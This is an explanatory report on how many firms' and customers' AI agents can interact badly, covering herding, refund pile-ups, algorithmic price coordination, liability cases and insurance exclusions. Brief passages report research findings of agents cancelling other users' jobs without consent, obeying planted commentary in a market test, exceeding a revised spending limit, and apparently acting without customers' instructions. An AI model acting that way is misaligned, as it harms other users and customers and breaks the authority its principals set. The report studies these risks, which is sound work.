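Many of the messages a customer-service agent receives may soon come from other agents acting for customers. Firms are used to customers who find it tedious to compare prices, chase a refund or move a bank account, but an agent can do these things in seconds and repeat them every hour at almost no cost. If thousands of customers' agents run on the same few models and read the same prices, many will probably make the same choice at the same time. The firms' agents would then react to those choices, and the customers' agents would react in turn.

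*Institutional AI* (2026) traces economists' research on such feedback back to 1999, when the main concern was sellers' automated repricing. Language models extend this feedback to ordinary shoppers. According to NatWest, a British bank, merchants worry that agents will compare them only on price. A person may go back to a shop out of habit, but an agent told to find the lowest price has no reason to.

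### Three van-hire firms and 900 agents

Suppose 900 couriers each hire a van every day from one of three firms, A, B and C. A firm charges $100 if it had 300 customers the day before, with $1 added for every 100 customers above that or taken off for every 100 below. Every morning, each courier's agent picks the cheapest firm. If two firms tie, the agents pick the one listed after the previous day's busiest firm, so a crowd moves from A to B to C and then back to A.

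One morning A offers a $1 discount, and all 900 agents choose it. The next day A raises its price to $106, while B and C, which had no customers, cut theirs to $97. All 900 agents move to B. On the third day B raises its price to $106, and they all move to C. A gets them back on the fourth day, and the agents keep moving among A, B and C long after the discount has ended.

The couriers suffer because each firm has a limited number of vans. If each firm owns 400 vans, then 500 couriers get none each day, while 800 vans stand idle at the other two firms. The higher prices don't hurt the couriers, because they have left a firm by the time it charges $106.

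Now suppose only a tenth of each firm's customers reconsider each day and the rest stay where they are. After the discount, A's customers rise from 300 to 360, and its price the next day is only $100.60. After about a month the three firms settle into a much smaller swing:

| Agents that reconsider each day | Customers at the busiest and quietest firms | Lowest and highest price | Couriers without a van |
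|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 and 0 | $97.00 and $106.00 | 500 |
| Half | 514 and 129 | $98.29 and $102.14 | 114 |
| A tenth | 332 and 269 | $99.69 and $100.32 | 0 |

Slower agents also have a drawback, because if A doubled its price permanently, nearly half of its customers would still be with it a week later.

### Refunds, rooms and deposits

Refund claims can pile up in the same way. Suppose a storm leaves 10,000 travellers with claims against an airline that can settle 1,500 a day. If the travellers file 1,000 claims a day for ten days, no queue forms. If all their agents file within an hour, the last traveller waits about a week. After the first day, 8,500 claims remain unanswered, and if the agents file each of them again the next morning, the airline has 17,000 requests from 8,500 travellers.

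Agents that make bookings can create an apparent shortage. Suppose 300 stranded travellers need rooms in a town that has 600, and each traveller's agent reserves a room at two hotels while it compares them. Every room in town now looks taken, though half will be empty that night. Agents that find no rooms may learn to reserve earlier and hold more.

Bank withdrawals are more dangerous because each one gives the remaining depositors more reason to leave, whereas when couriers crowd into one firm, its price rises and drives them away. Suppose a bank can pay out 20 per cent of its deposits before it has to borrow, and a false rumour spreads that it is failing. If all the depositors' agents react at once, the bank runs out of cash that morning. If a tenth of the remaining depositors reconsider and leave each day, the bank has lost 19 per cent after two days and runs short on the third. The delay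 gives it time to borrow or to disprove the rumour. Deposit insurance also gives most customers less reason to run.

### When every agent reads the same information

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a swing much like the couriers', produced with real models. The researchers put agents in groups of 16 and gave each agent one job and a choice of two simulated computing services: A, which could process six jobs per round, and B, which could process two. The agents could see how many requests each service had received and refused in the previous round. In all 12 groups, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, every agent first chose A. The ten that A refused all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. When the researchers hid the counts, refused agents mostly tried A again, and the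 jobs finished sooner.

In another test, nine agents learned that A had just recovered from a failure. A had room for six jobs and B for two, so eight jobs could finish. With four of the five models, all or nearly all of the agents chose A, and only about six jobs finished. Telling agents how many others were waiting did not solve the problem. With Claude Haiku 5.5, every agent still chose A.

A small difference between the agents sometimes increased the number of completed jobs. When each agent was given a different random number, without instructions for using it, completed jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all nine agents were given the same number, completed jobs with GPT-6.1 Sol fell to 5.1. Haiku did not use the numbers. Real customers' agents have different budgets, histories and instructions, so they may spread out more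 than these nearly identical ones, but the effect would probably depend on the model.

Shared information can also make a market work better if it is accurate. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in a single asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders were language models, which saw an estimate of the true value, and the rest traded at random. Each simulation used only one model, and the price moved with the balance of buying and selling. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models.

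Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, the price was now five to seven times further from the true value than when all traders acted at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the commentary was neutral.

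The false commentary was a severe test because it included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly reflects agents following planted text. Ross and colleagues also ran each condition only three times. They report that more capable models traded more alike, even when they came from different developers. This fits the earlier evidence on shared errors, but the finding is based on only seven models.

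Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs that followed similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. In customer service, the nearest equivalent might be thousands of travellers' agents demanding refunds within minutes of a false report that an airline is about to go bankrupt. No such case appears in the studies or news reports discussed here.

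Ross and colleagues also outlined, but did not test, a loop in medical billing similar to the refund spiral above. Hospitals' agents would learn to claim as much as the rules allow, and insurers' agents would learn to refuse more.

### One agent for each customer

Customers' agents can also interfere with one another without forming a crowd. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four settings where users compete for something scarce. The teams did worse on average in every setting.

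The clinic setting is the closest to customer service. Between 17 and 52 patients' agents dealt with a clinic whose calendar was full, and some patients needed urgent appointments. An attempt succeeded if the urgent patient got a slot in time and the patient who lost that slot got another. When patients gave their medical details over several calls, teams running on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the single agent. Teams running on GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the single agent. Most of the gap for GPT-5.6-sol disappeared when patients gave all their details in one call.

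In a setting where researchers' agents shared a computing budget, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 per cent as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, depending on the model, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Group food orders and bookings failed for a more ordinary reason, bad timing. One user had a special request, which was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order. But in a third to a half of cases, that agent placed the order before the message had reached its context, the text the model works from. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then met the request in 73 per cent of reruns, compared with 45 per cent without the rule.

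Better instructions also closed the gap in the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, use information from other callers and book before ending the call. Opus 5 teams then succeeded in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent. A clinic could put such rules into its own booking system, but it could not write the instructions for its patients' agents.

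### How far do the simulations carry over?

The clinic experiment was harsher than real life in that patients' agents could move other patients' appointments, which a real clinic would probably not allow. A clinic's own staff or agent would manage the calendar and could act as the single coordinator that did better in the experiment. No such coordinator exists when travellers' agents deal with many competing airlines and hotels, so the experiment's results may apply better to that case.

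Every user in these simulations had an agent, whereas most customers still act for themselves. Mastercard, which has an interest in promoting payments by agents, reports that only one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase without them. The British retailer John Lewis said that searches from AI agents had risen from 0.3 per cent to 2.5 per cent in a year, according to *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. If only 2.5 per cent of the 900 couriers used agents and the others never switched firms, a firm's price would change by less than 25 cents even if all the agents switched every day. But the John Lewis share grew eightfold in a year, and a service with little spare capacity could have trouble at a much lower share of agents than a shop would.

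### High prices without an agreement

Agents that react quickly can also hold prices steady at a level that is bad for customers. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price and €600 at a low one, and a station that undercuts the other earns €1,600 a day until its rival responds. If the rival takes a week to respond, the station that undercuts earns an extra €4,200, more than it would lose in ten days of low prices afterwards. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the gain is only €25, and an hour and a half of low prices cancels it, so neither station has a reason to cut its price, even though the owners have never spoken.

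Software can learn this behaviour by trial and error. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which simple learning programs settled on high prices in a simulated market. They punished a price cut by cutting their own prices, then returned to the high price.

The strongest field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that adopting the software raised profit margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

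Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, put the increases at about 15 per cent on average and almost 40 per cent in two- and three-station markets where every station had adopted. The lower figures of 9 and 28 per cent come from an early working paper by Assad and her colleagues, and the 28 per cent covers only two-station markets. All these figures are increases in margins (the pump price minus the station's costs), so pump prices rose by much smaller percentages.

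The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms. But in markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with one of their own, as in the example above. High margins alone would be weaker evidence of coordination, because Brown and MacKay showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even when firms compete.

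The German software set posted prices and did not talk to customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cites experiments in which pricing agents built on language models also settled on high prices, but notes that real deployments are too recent to have produced much public data. Most research on pricing algorithms assumes that every firm uses the same one. Shopping agents might not protect customers. *Institutional AI* cites research in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the agents' biases, again without any agreement.

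### What the banks saw and what they fear

On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and data breaches. The Express Tribune reported that their concerns included agents that enter card details directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks want firms to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction.

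These were warnings about what could happen, and they concerned individual purchases more than large numbers of agents. The banks also have a commercial interest in the rules. Pizzolato (2026) pointed out in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment companies and financial start-ups were already pressing ahead with the technology.

A month later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article based largely on unnamed sources, that major American banks had detected agents they had not approved inside customers' accounts. Usually a customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks forbid. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said shared logins probably explained many of the cases.

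Some banks also saw agents contact call centres or appear to act without the customer's instructions, though many banks cannot tell whether a customer has directed an agent's actions. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although Mills reported that the bank had begun to block outside agents.

The worst outcomes are still hypothetical. Bank executives worry that an agent that can make payments could wrongly move a customer's money, but Mills reported no such losses and no case of many agents withdrawing money together. The next section discusses who would have to pay for such losses.

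Most banks allow, or plan to allow, agents to read account information but not to move money. This restriction would slow a bank run but might not prevent it, since thousands of agents could still advise their owners to withdraw on the same morning.

### The brakes that already exist

Markets and services already have ways to damp such swings. A van-hire firm that has run out of vans stops taking bookings, and a courier it turns away can try another firm the same morning. Sellers don't have to change their prices every day. Customers also differ in where they live and how long they can wait, so the cheapest seller is not the best choice for everyone. Banks limit how much a customer can withdraw or transfer in a day.

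The experiments partly support this reply. When Ezaki and colleagues gave agents an extra round, or cut the number of jobs to what service A could handle, the agents still crowded into A, but no job missed its deadline as a result. For ordinary shopping, where stock is plentiful and an hour's delay hardly matters, these brakes are probably enough.

Queues are a less reliable check on demand when a shock creates more of it than a service can handle. A long queue puts people off, but an agent can wait in several queues at once. Publishing the length of the queue might make the overload worse, because the agents in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues moved together when they could see the previous round's requests. Reid and colleagues note that some systems are designed on the assumption that a person is using them, and firms may have set their queues and limits with people in mind.

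Limits on individual accounts do not cap the total that customers can withdraw at once. If a bank lets each customer withdraw $1,000 a day, agents acting for 200,000 customers can still withdraw $200 million in one day. Slowing them collectively would take a limit on total withdrawals, such as the circuit breakers that a later section covers.

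## Who is answerable when the harm crosses several firms?

A customer who loses money through the combined actions of several firms' agents can go uncompensated because nobody can establish which agent caused the loss and which firm or person was behind it. Even when those facts are clear, the law may not settle who pays. If it does, a firm that could not have prevented the loss may have to pay. The customer then gets her money, but the firm that could prevent a similar loss has little reason to do so.

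### Correct records and a missing room

In the refund example, the airline's first agent wrote "booking" when the traveller meant only her flight, so she got $600 back and lost her $150 hotel room. Suppose the last available room in town costs $240. She is now $90 worse off and asks the companies to look into it.

| Record | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's refund agent | A cancelled flight, a rule that allows a full refund, and a $600 refund | The traveller's own message |
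| Hotel's agent | A request from a known partner, a released room and $150 returned | The reason for the request |
| Payment firm's agent | An instruction marked "authorised" and $600 credited to the right card | What the traveller had asked for |

The amounts agree, and an auditor who checked each record against its firm's rules would find nothing wrong. The mistake is visible in the log of the airline's first agent, where the traveller's message appears next to the note that misreports it. If her own assistant had written "booking", that log would look correct too, and the only accurate version of her request would be on her phone.

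### Why the logs do not join up

Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. Each firm can log what its own agents do, but the records stay within the firm, and nothing links them to other firms' records. The airline may file the case under a booking reference, the hotel under a reservation number and the payment firm under a transaction number. One firm may keep whole conversations and another only the final action. Some logs also disappear before anyone needs them, as Gainsight found after its token theft.

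Firms also need a reliable way to tell whose agent they dealt with. Reid and colleagues warn that without one, a reconstructed trace can point to an agent that belongs to none of the firms involved. A later section covers the shared identities and signed logs that could fix this.

A complete set of logs would show what each agent did, but not necessarily why. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a language model asked to explain its reasoning will give a plausible account that may not be true. This hardly matters for the refund, because the logs show the wrong word. It matters more if an agent refuses a claim and someone has to decide whether the cause was the model, the firm's instructions or an incorrect customer record.

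Firms may not want to share their logs. A hotel that gave its logs to an airline would be disclosing other guests' details and possibly evidence against itself. When many firms' agents make the same mistake independently, no chain of messages links the cases, so someone would have to compare them.

### Deals that nobody approved

Inside one company, a manager who spots a bad order can usually cancel it. Once the order has gone to another company, that company may already have shipped the goods, set aside stock or hired subcontractors, and it will want someone to pay for that. Data sent to another firm is even harder to recover, because the sender cannot control what the recipient's agent does with it.

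Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent is negotiating to buy servers. The company authorised the agent to spend up to $20,000, then realised it had meant $10,000 and lowered the limit in its own system. The agent had checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation, which lasted several days, so it closed a deal above the new limit. The seller has a deal that looked valid when it was made, so the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the agent committed would have caught the problem.

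Both parties in this case have a reasonable complaint. The buyer never wanted the deal, and the seller could not see the buyer's internal limit. The United Nations has a model law on automated contracting, a template that countries can adopt. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes it, a firm is responsible for the deals its automated system makes unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under that rule, the buyer would have to pay for the servers.

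The hotel could likewise argue that it was entitled to rely on the airline's request. But the traveller could reply that the room was hers and the airline had no authority to give it up. The answer would depend on the contracts for her trip, which determine what she bought and from whom, and would have little to do with AI.

### A firm and its own chatbot

A customer's simplest claim is against the firm whose agent she dealt with. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay for its chatbot's bad advice. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused because its policy did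 not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to another page of the website that gave the correct policy.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

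The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. In a message to an academic mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The tribunal also added up the two fares wrongly, which cost Moffatt C$10. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but did not supply a copy, so the tribunal never decided whether such terms could have protected the airline.

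The case also involved only one company and one false statement. The traveller in the refund example did not rely on a false statement. The airline's agent misread her request and acted on that misreading, so she would probably have to argue that the airline broke its contract or handled her request carelessly. She still has a company to claim against, though, and after the ruling that company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software.

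### When is a supplier answerable for its clients' decisions?

If a shared model causes the same error at hundreds of firms, the supplier may be the only company that could have prevented it. In the most important American case on a supplier's liability, a job applicant sued Workday, which supplied screening software, rather than the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at those companies and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

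In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed much of the case to proceed. Federal laws against job discrimination treat "any agent" of an employer as an employer. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts for another, so it refers to Workday rather than its software. The court held that a supplier can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants.

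The judge, Rita Lin, tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a supplier knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the supplier were not liable either, apparently nobody would be. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older applicants. The spreadsheet maker is not the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

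By analogy, a company whose model decides who gets a refund looks more like Workday, while a platform that only stores customer records looks more like the spreadsheet maker. But the ruling rests on the wording of discrimination laws, so a traveller wrongly refused a refund could not use it directly. The court also ruled early in the case, when it had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination.

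The case has grown since then. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of a nationwide group, which requires clearing only a "low bar", as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. In June 2026 Lin ruled that people outside California can also sue under California law because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

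Workday argues that its clients make the hiring decisions. A spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". On 10 November 2026 the company asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each client switches on and configures the disputed features, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as a client's agent. Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 or more people who joined the age claim. It says applicants reported the same rejections and unanswered applications from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

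These are one side's arguments, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027, but they show how the gaps can combine. More than three years after Mobley sued, the parties still disagree about which applicants the software scored, and that attribution question affects whether anyone pays. If the court accepts that each client's use of the software is a separate matter, people harmed by one supplier's fault could have to bring thousands of separate lawsuits because of small differences in settings.

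### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says the rule applies from 1 January 2026 and calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

AB 316 may ban a defence that hardly existed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with this defence. Its one example of an attempt is Air Canada. The committee relied on a news report that the airline had called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but in the decision that phrase is the tribunal's summary of what the airline's argument implied.

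The technology lobby group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about an AI system. The enacted law lets defendants present evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable and on the fault of any other person or company. A customer must still prove her whole case. The airline can't argue in a Californian court that its agent acted by itself, but it can make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. It can also blame other firms, by arguing that the hotel should have checked the request or that the supplier's model was at fault.

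### What the EU's new product law leaves out

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), goes much further for a limited set of losses. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A person who suffers covered damage from a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. A company that presents itself as a product's maker by putting its own name on it counts as the manufacturer, which could include an airline that presents a bought-in agent as its own. The maker of a defective component, such as a model, can be liable too.

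Suppose a photo-storage company's agent misunderstands a request and deletes a customer's family pictures. If the customer shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if she shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

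If the storage company and its model provider are both liable, the customer can claim the whole amount from either, and the two firms can divide it between themselves. Neither can reduce what it owes her by showing that an outsider also contributed. In California, by contrast, the fault of others remains part of the defence. For damage of this kind, the directive makes it easier to establish what happened, gives the customer someone who must pay, and can shift the final cost to the company that made the faulty part.

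The traveller would get nothing under the directive. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It covers financial losses only when they result from such damage, so it excludes her $90 and a wrongly refused refund. It also excludes property that the owner uses only for work, data used for professional purposes, and any claim by a company for its own losses. Most of the harm described in earlier sections, such as unpaid refunds, overpayments and days without service, is therefore excluded. Customers can still bring claims under national contract and negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

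### How supplier contracts divide the loss

Once the airline has compensated its customers, it may try to recover the money from the supplier of its AI agent. But standard contracts for business software commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Large clients can negotiate better terms, though those contracts are rarely public.

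Suppose an agent supplier has 1,000 clients that each pay it $50,000 a year, and a fault makes every client's agent overpay $400,000 in refunds. If contracts cap the supplier's liability at one year's fees, each client recovers at most an eighth of its loss. Together, the clients bear at least $350 million of the $400 million loss, although none of them could have found or fixed the fault.

Removing the cap might not help much. The capped claims already total $50 million, the supplier's entire yearly income from these clients. Without the cap, the supplier would owe $400 million and would probably go bankrupt before paying. A cap that seems low for a single claim may be close to the most the supplier can pay when all its clients have the same problem. Insurance could cover some of the shortfall, unless the policy excludes AI losses, which the next section discusses.

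If the airline bought the agent from another firm, it also has no contract with the model's developer. The developer's contract is with the agent supplier and may have its own liability cap. Less of the loss is recoverable at each step back from the customer.

A contract between two companies does not usually limit what a customer can claim from either of them. Under the European Union's directive, no contract term can reduce what the injured person is owed for the damage it covers. Companies have more freedom to divide the loss among themselves. A manufacturer can agree to give up its right to recover money from a small company that supplied a defective software component. This helps small suppliers enter the market, but it leaves the loss with a firm that did not write the faulty code.

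### When the customer's own agent pays by mistake

Suppose the traveller tells her own assistant to buy a seat for Friday for up to $300, and it buys a non-refundable seat for Saturday for $280. The airline sold what the assistant ordered, and the bank paid the right company. The traveller gave the assistant permission to spend money, but not on that ticket. Protections for customers whose cards are stolen don't obviously apply, because nobody stole her card.

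FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives*, a 2025 overview of AI agents in finance, concludes that the usual ways of resolving payment errors may give results that vary with the circumstances, which raises the risk that consumers bear the losses. It calls for clearer rules on who is responsible.

The circumstances can be hard to tell apart because the bank sees the same $280 payment in each case. If the assistant misread the date, the traveller's best claim may be against the assistant's developer, whose terms may exclude it. If the airline's website showed the wrong date, she could argue misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. If someone had misled the assistant by planting an instruction on a web page, the case would look more like fraud.

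Some payment systems record that an agent was involved. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, according to Reid and colleagues, the merchant and the banks on both sides can each recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase. This helps with attribution but doesn't decide who pays for any harm. Mills reported that some customers break their bank's rules by giving an agent their password. They are in a worse position, because the bank may be unable to tell the agent's payments from the customer's own.

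### Does the law need new rules for agents?

The rulings give some support to the view that AI agents do not need special liability rules. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* applied only the ordinary law of negligence. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin rejected Workday's suggestion to wait for new legislation, because Congress had already included agents in the definition of an employer. Contract law has long dealt with employees who exceed their authority, and a firm that profits from an agent's work can reasonably be expected to pay for the agent's mistakes. On this view, special rules could do harm, particularly if they treated an AI system as a legal person, because the company behind it could then shift liability to a defendant that has no money.

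*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues for changing existing rules, which assume that the responsible firm can foresee a risk and control it. The paper is more about what regulators demand of firms than what customers can claim in court, but the underlying problem is the same. When an airline buys an agent, only the developer knows the model's weaknesses, and only the airline knows how the agent will be used. Some risks appear only when the parts run together, so neither company knows about them. The paper cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors are too unpredictable to count as foreseeable, which would weaken negligence claims in particular.

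Its fairly modest proposal would keep the firm that uses the agent as the main responsible party, but regulators would also place duties on developers and suppliers according to what each knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft helped fund the work, but the proposal would put more duties on companies like Microsoft, so the funding is not a strong reason to doubt it.

The two views disagree less than they seem to. Existing law is fairly good at giving customers someone to claim against, usually the firm that deployed the agent, and there is little evidence that firms escape liability by blaming the AI. The law is much worse at making the right company prevent the next failure. Suppose a flaw in a shared model costs each of 1,000 firms $2,000 a year, and the developer could fix it for $100,000. The fix would save the firms $2 million a year in total, but each loses too little to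 spend much on finding the flaw or pressing the developer to fix it. If contracts protect the developer from most claims, it has little financial reason to act unless it expects to lose clients.

Firms are free to write better contracts, as defenders of existing law can point out, and this works when a firm can see the risk and the supplier can afford to pay for it. It works less well when each firm sees only its own small share of the harm and all the claims arrive together, as happens in the failures that matter most here.

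Customers have a similar problem. Moffatt waited 15 months for C$812.02. If 200,000 travellers lost $90 each through the same fault, the total would be $18 million, but few would pursue a claim for 15 months to recover $90. They would bear the loss unless they could sue as a group or a regulator acted for them.

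## How likely is a failure across many firms, and how large could it be?

Outages that stop several firms' customer-facing agents at once already happen about every two and a half months, with at least seven between June 2025 and October 2026. It is much harder to estimate how likely many firms' agents are to keep running but make costly mistakes at the same time, or how large the losses would be.

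There is good reason to worry about a failure across many firms, because they share models, their agents' errors are correlated, and their contracts leave them with most of a shared loss. Losses could also grow because firms can give their agents new powers at any time. An agent that misreads one clause in a hundred does little damage while it only answers questions, but the same error rate becomes expensive once it can pay refunds without approval.

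### The Zurich–St. Gallen report

On 23 November 2026 the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report on how AI failures could spread between companies. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes the report's two mechanisms. The first, "concentration", is common-cause failure through a shared provider, model or infrastructure. The report also describes "correlation", meaning correlated errors that result from shared data, design or decision logic. A pattern of such errors might become clear only as complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits accumulate at different companies.

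The university's researchers interviewed 50 experts between July and September 2026. The joint team then sorted AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. In the first zone, losses are limited and understandable, as when one airline's agent quotes the wrong baggage fee. The second covers risks with a clear cause that can hit many companies, such as an outage at a model provider. In the third, nobody can easily trace the error or say who is liable. The case of the traveller whose doctor's letter three firms rejected would fit here. The fourth covers systemic risks whose causes and scale are almost impossible to determine in advance.

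The zones do not show how likely these failures are. The study did not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), and the Swiss technology magazine Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that the framework gives no failure probabilities. Of the 50 experts, 36 were Zurich executives. The report is therefore better evidence of one large insurer's concerns than of how serious the risks are for others.

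It also suggests early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable: rising premiums, lower coverage limits, more exclusions and stricter demands for documentation. Insurers set all of these terms, and they could tighten them because of a run of copyright lawsuits as well as because shared failures had become more likely.

### What insurers have begun to exclude

More than 60 American insurers asked regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI losses from their business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The paper cites a news report that state commissioners had approved over 80 per cent of such requests.

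The insurer W.R. Berkley uses the broadest wording, excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that the insurer could refuse to pay merely because a claimant alleged that AI was involved. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Berkley wrote the exclusion for three types of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers a firm's mistakes in serving its clients.

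The most widely available exclusions took effect in January 2026 and come from ISO, which writes standard policy language for American insurers. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from the insurance agents' association Big "I", ISO's definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create "content or responses". That clearly covers a customer-service agent. But the exclusions apply to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, so they would make little difference to a traveller's $90 claim. They would not affect overpaid refunds either, because liability insurance covers what a firm owes to others, not what it gives away by mistake.

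Insurers and analysts give several reasons for the exclusions. AIG told regulators that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably increase. CSIS stresses that insurers cannot see which models their clients use or how well the clients control them. A report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla concluded that loss histories become unreliable when the risk is systemic, according to Asia Insurance Review. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal that without them some insurers might refuse to cover a client at all.

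Insurers that have permission to exclude AI losses may choose not to. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own exclusion wording. In April 2026 the law firm Jones Day wrote in *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* that many existing policies still covered AI losses. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies applied to AI, not adding exclusions. However, ISO is drafting a further exclusion for AI agents, and in July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimated that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies whose premiums had never accounted for it. That company sells AI insurance, so it benefits if firms think their ordinary policies are inadequate.

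### Why a thousand claims at once are different

Insurers use many firms' premiums to cover a few firms' losses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million through its AI agent. The insurer collects $12,000 from each firm, or $12 million in total, and keeps another $8 million in reserve. If the losses are unrelated, about ten firms claim in a typical year, and the insurer runs out of money less than twice in 1,000 years on average.

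Now suppose all the losses come from a single flaw in a shared model, and that such a flaw occurs once in 100 years on average. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but in the year of the flaw all 1,000 firms file claims and the insurer owes $1 billion, of which it can pay only 2%.

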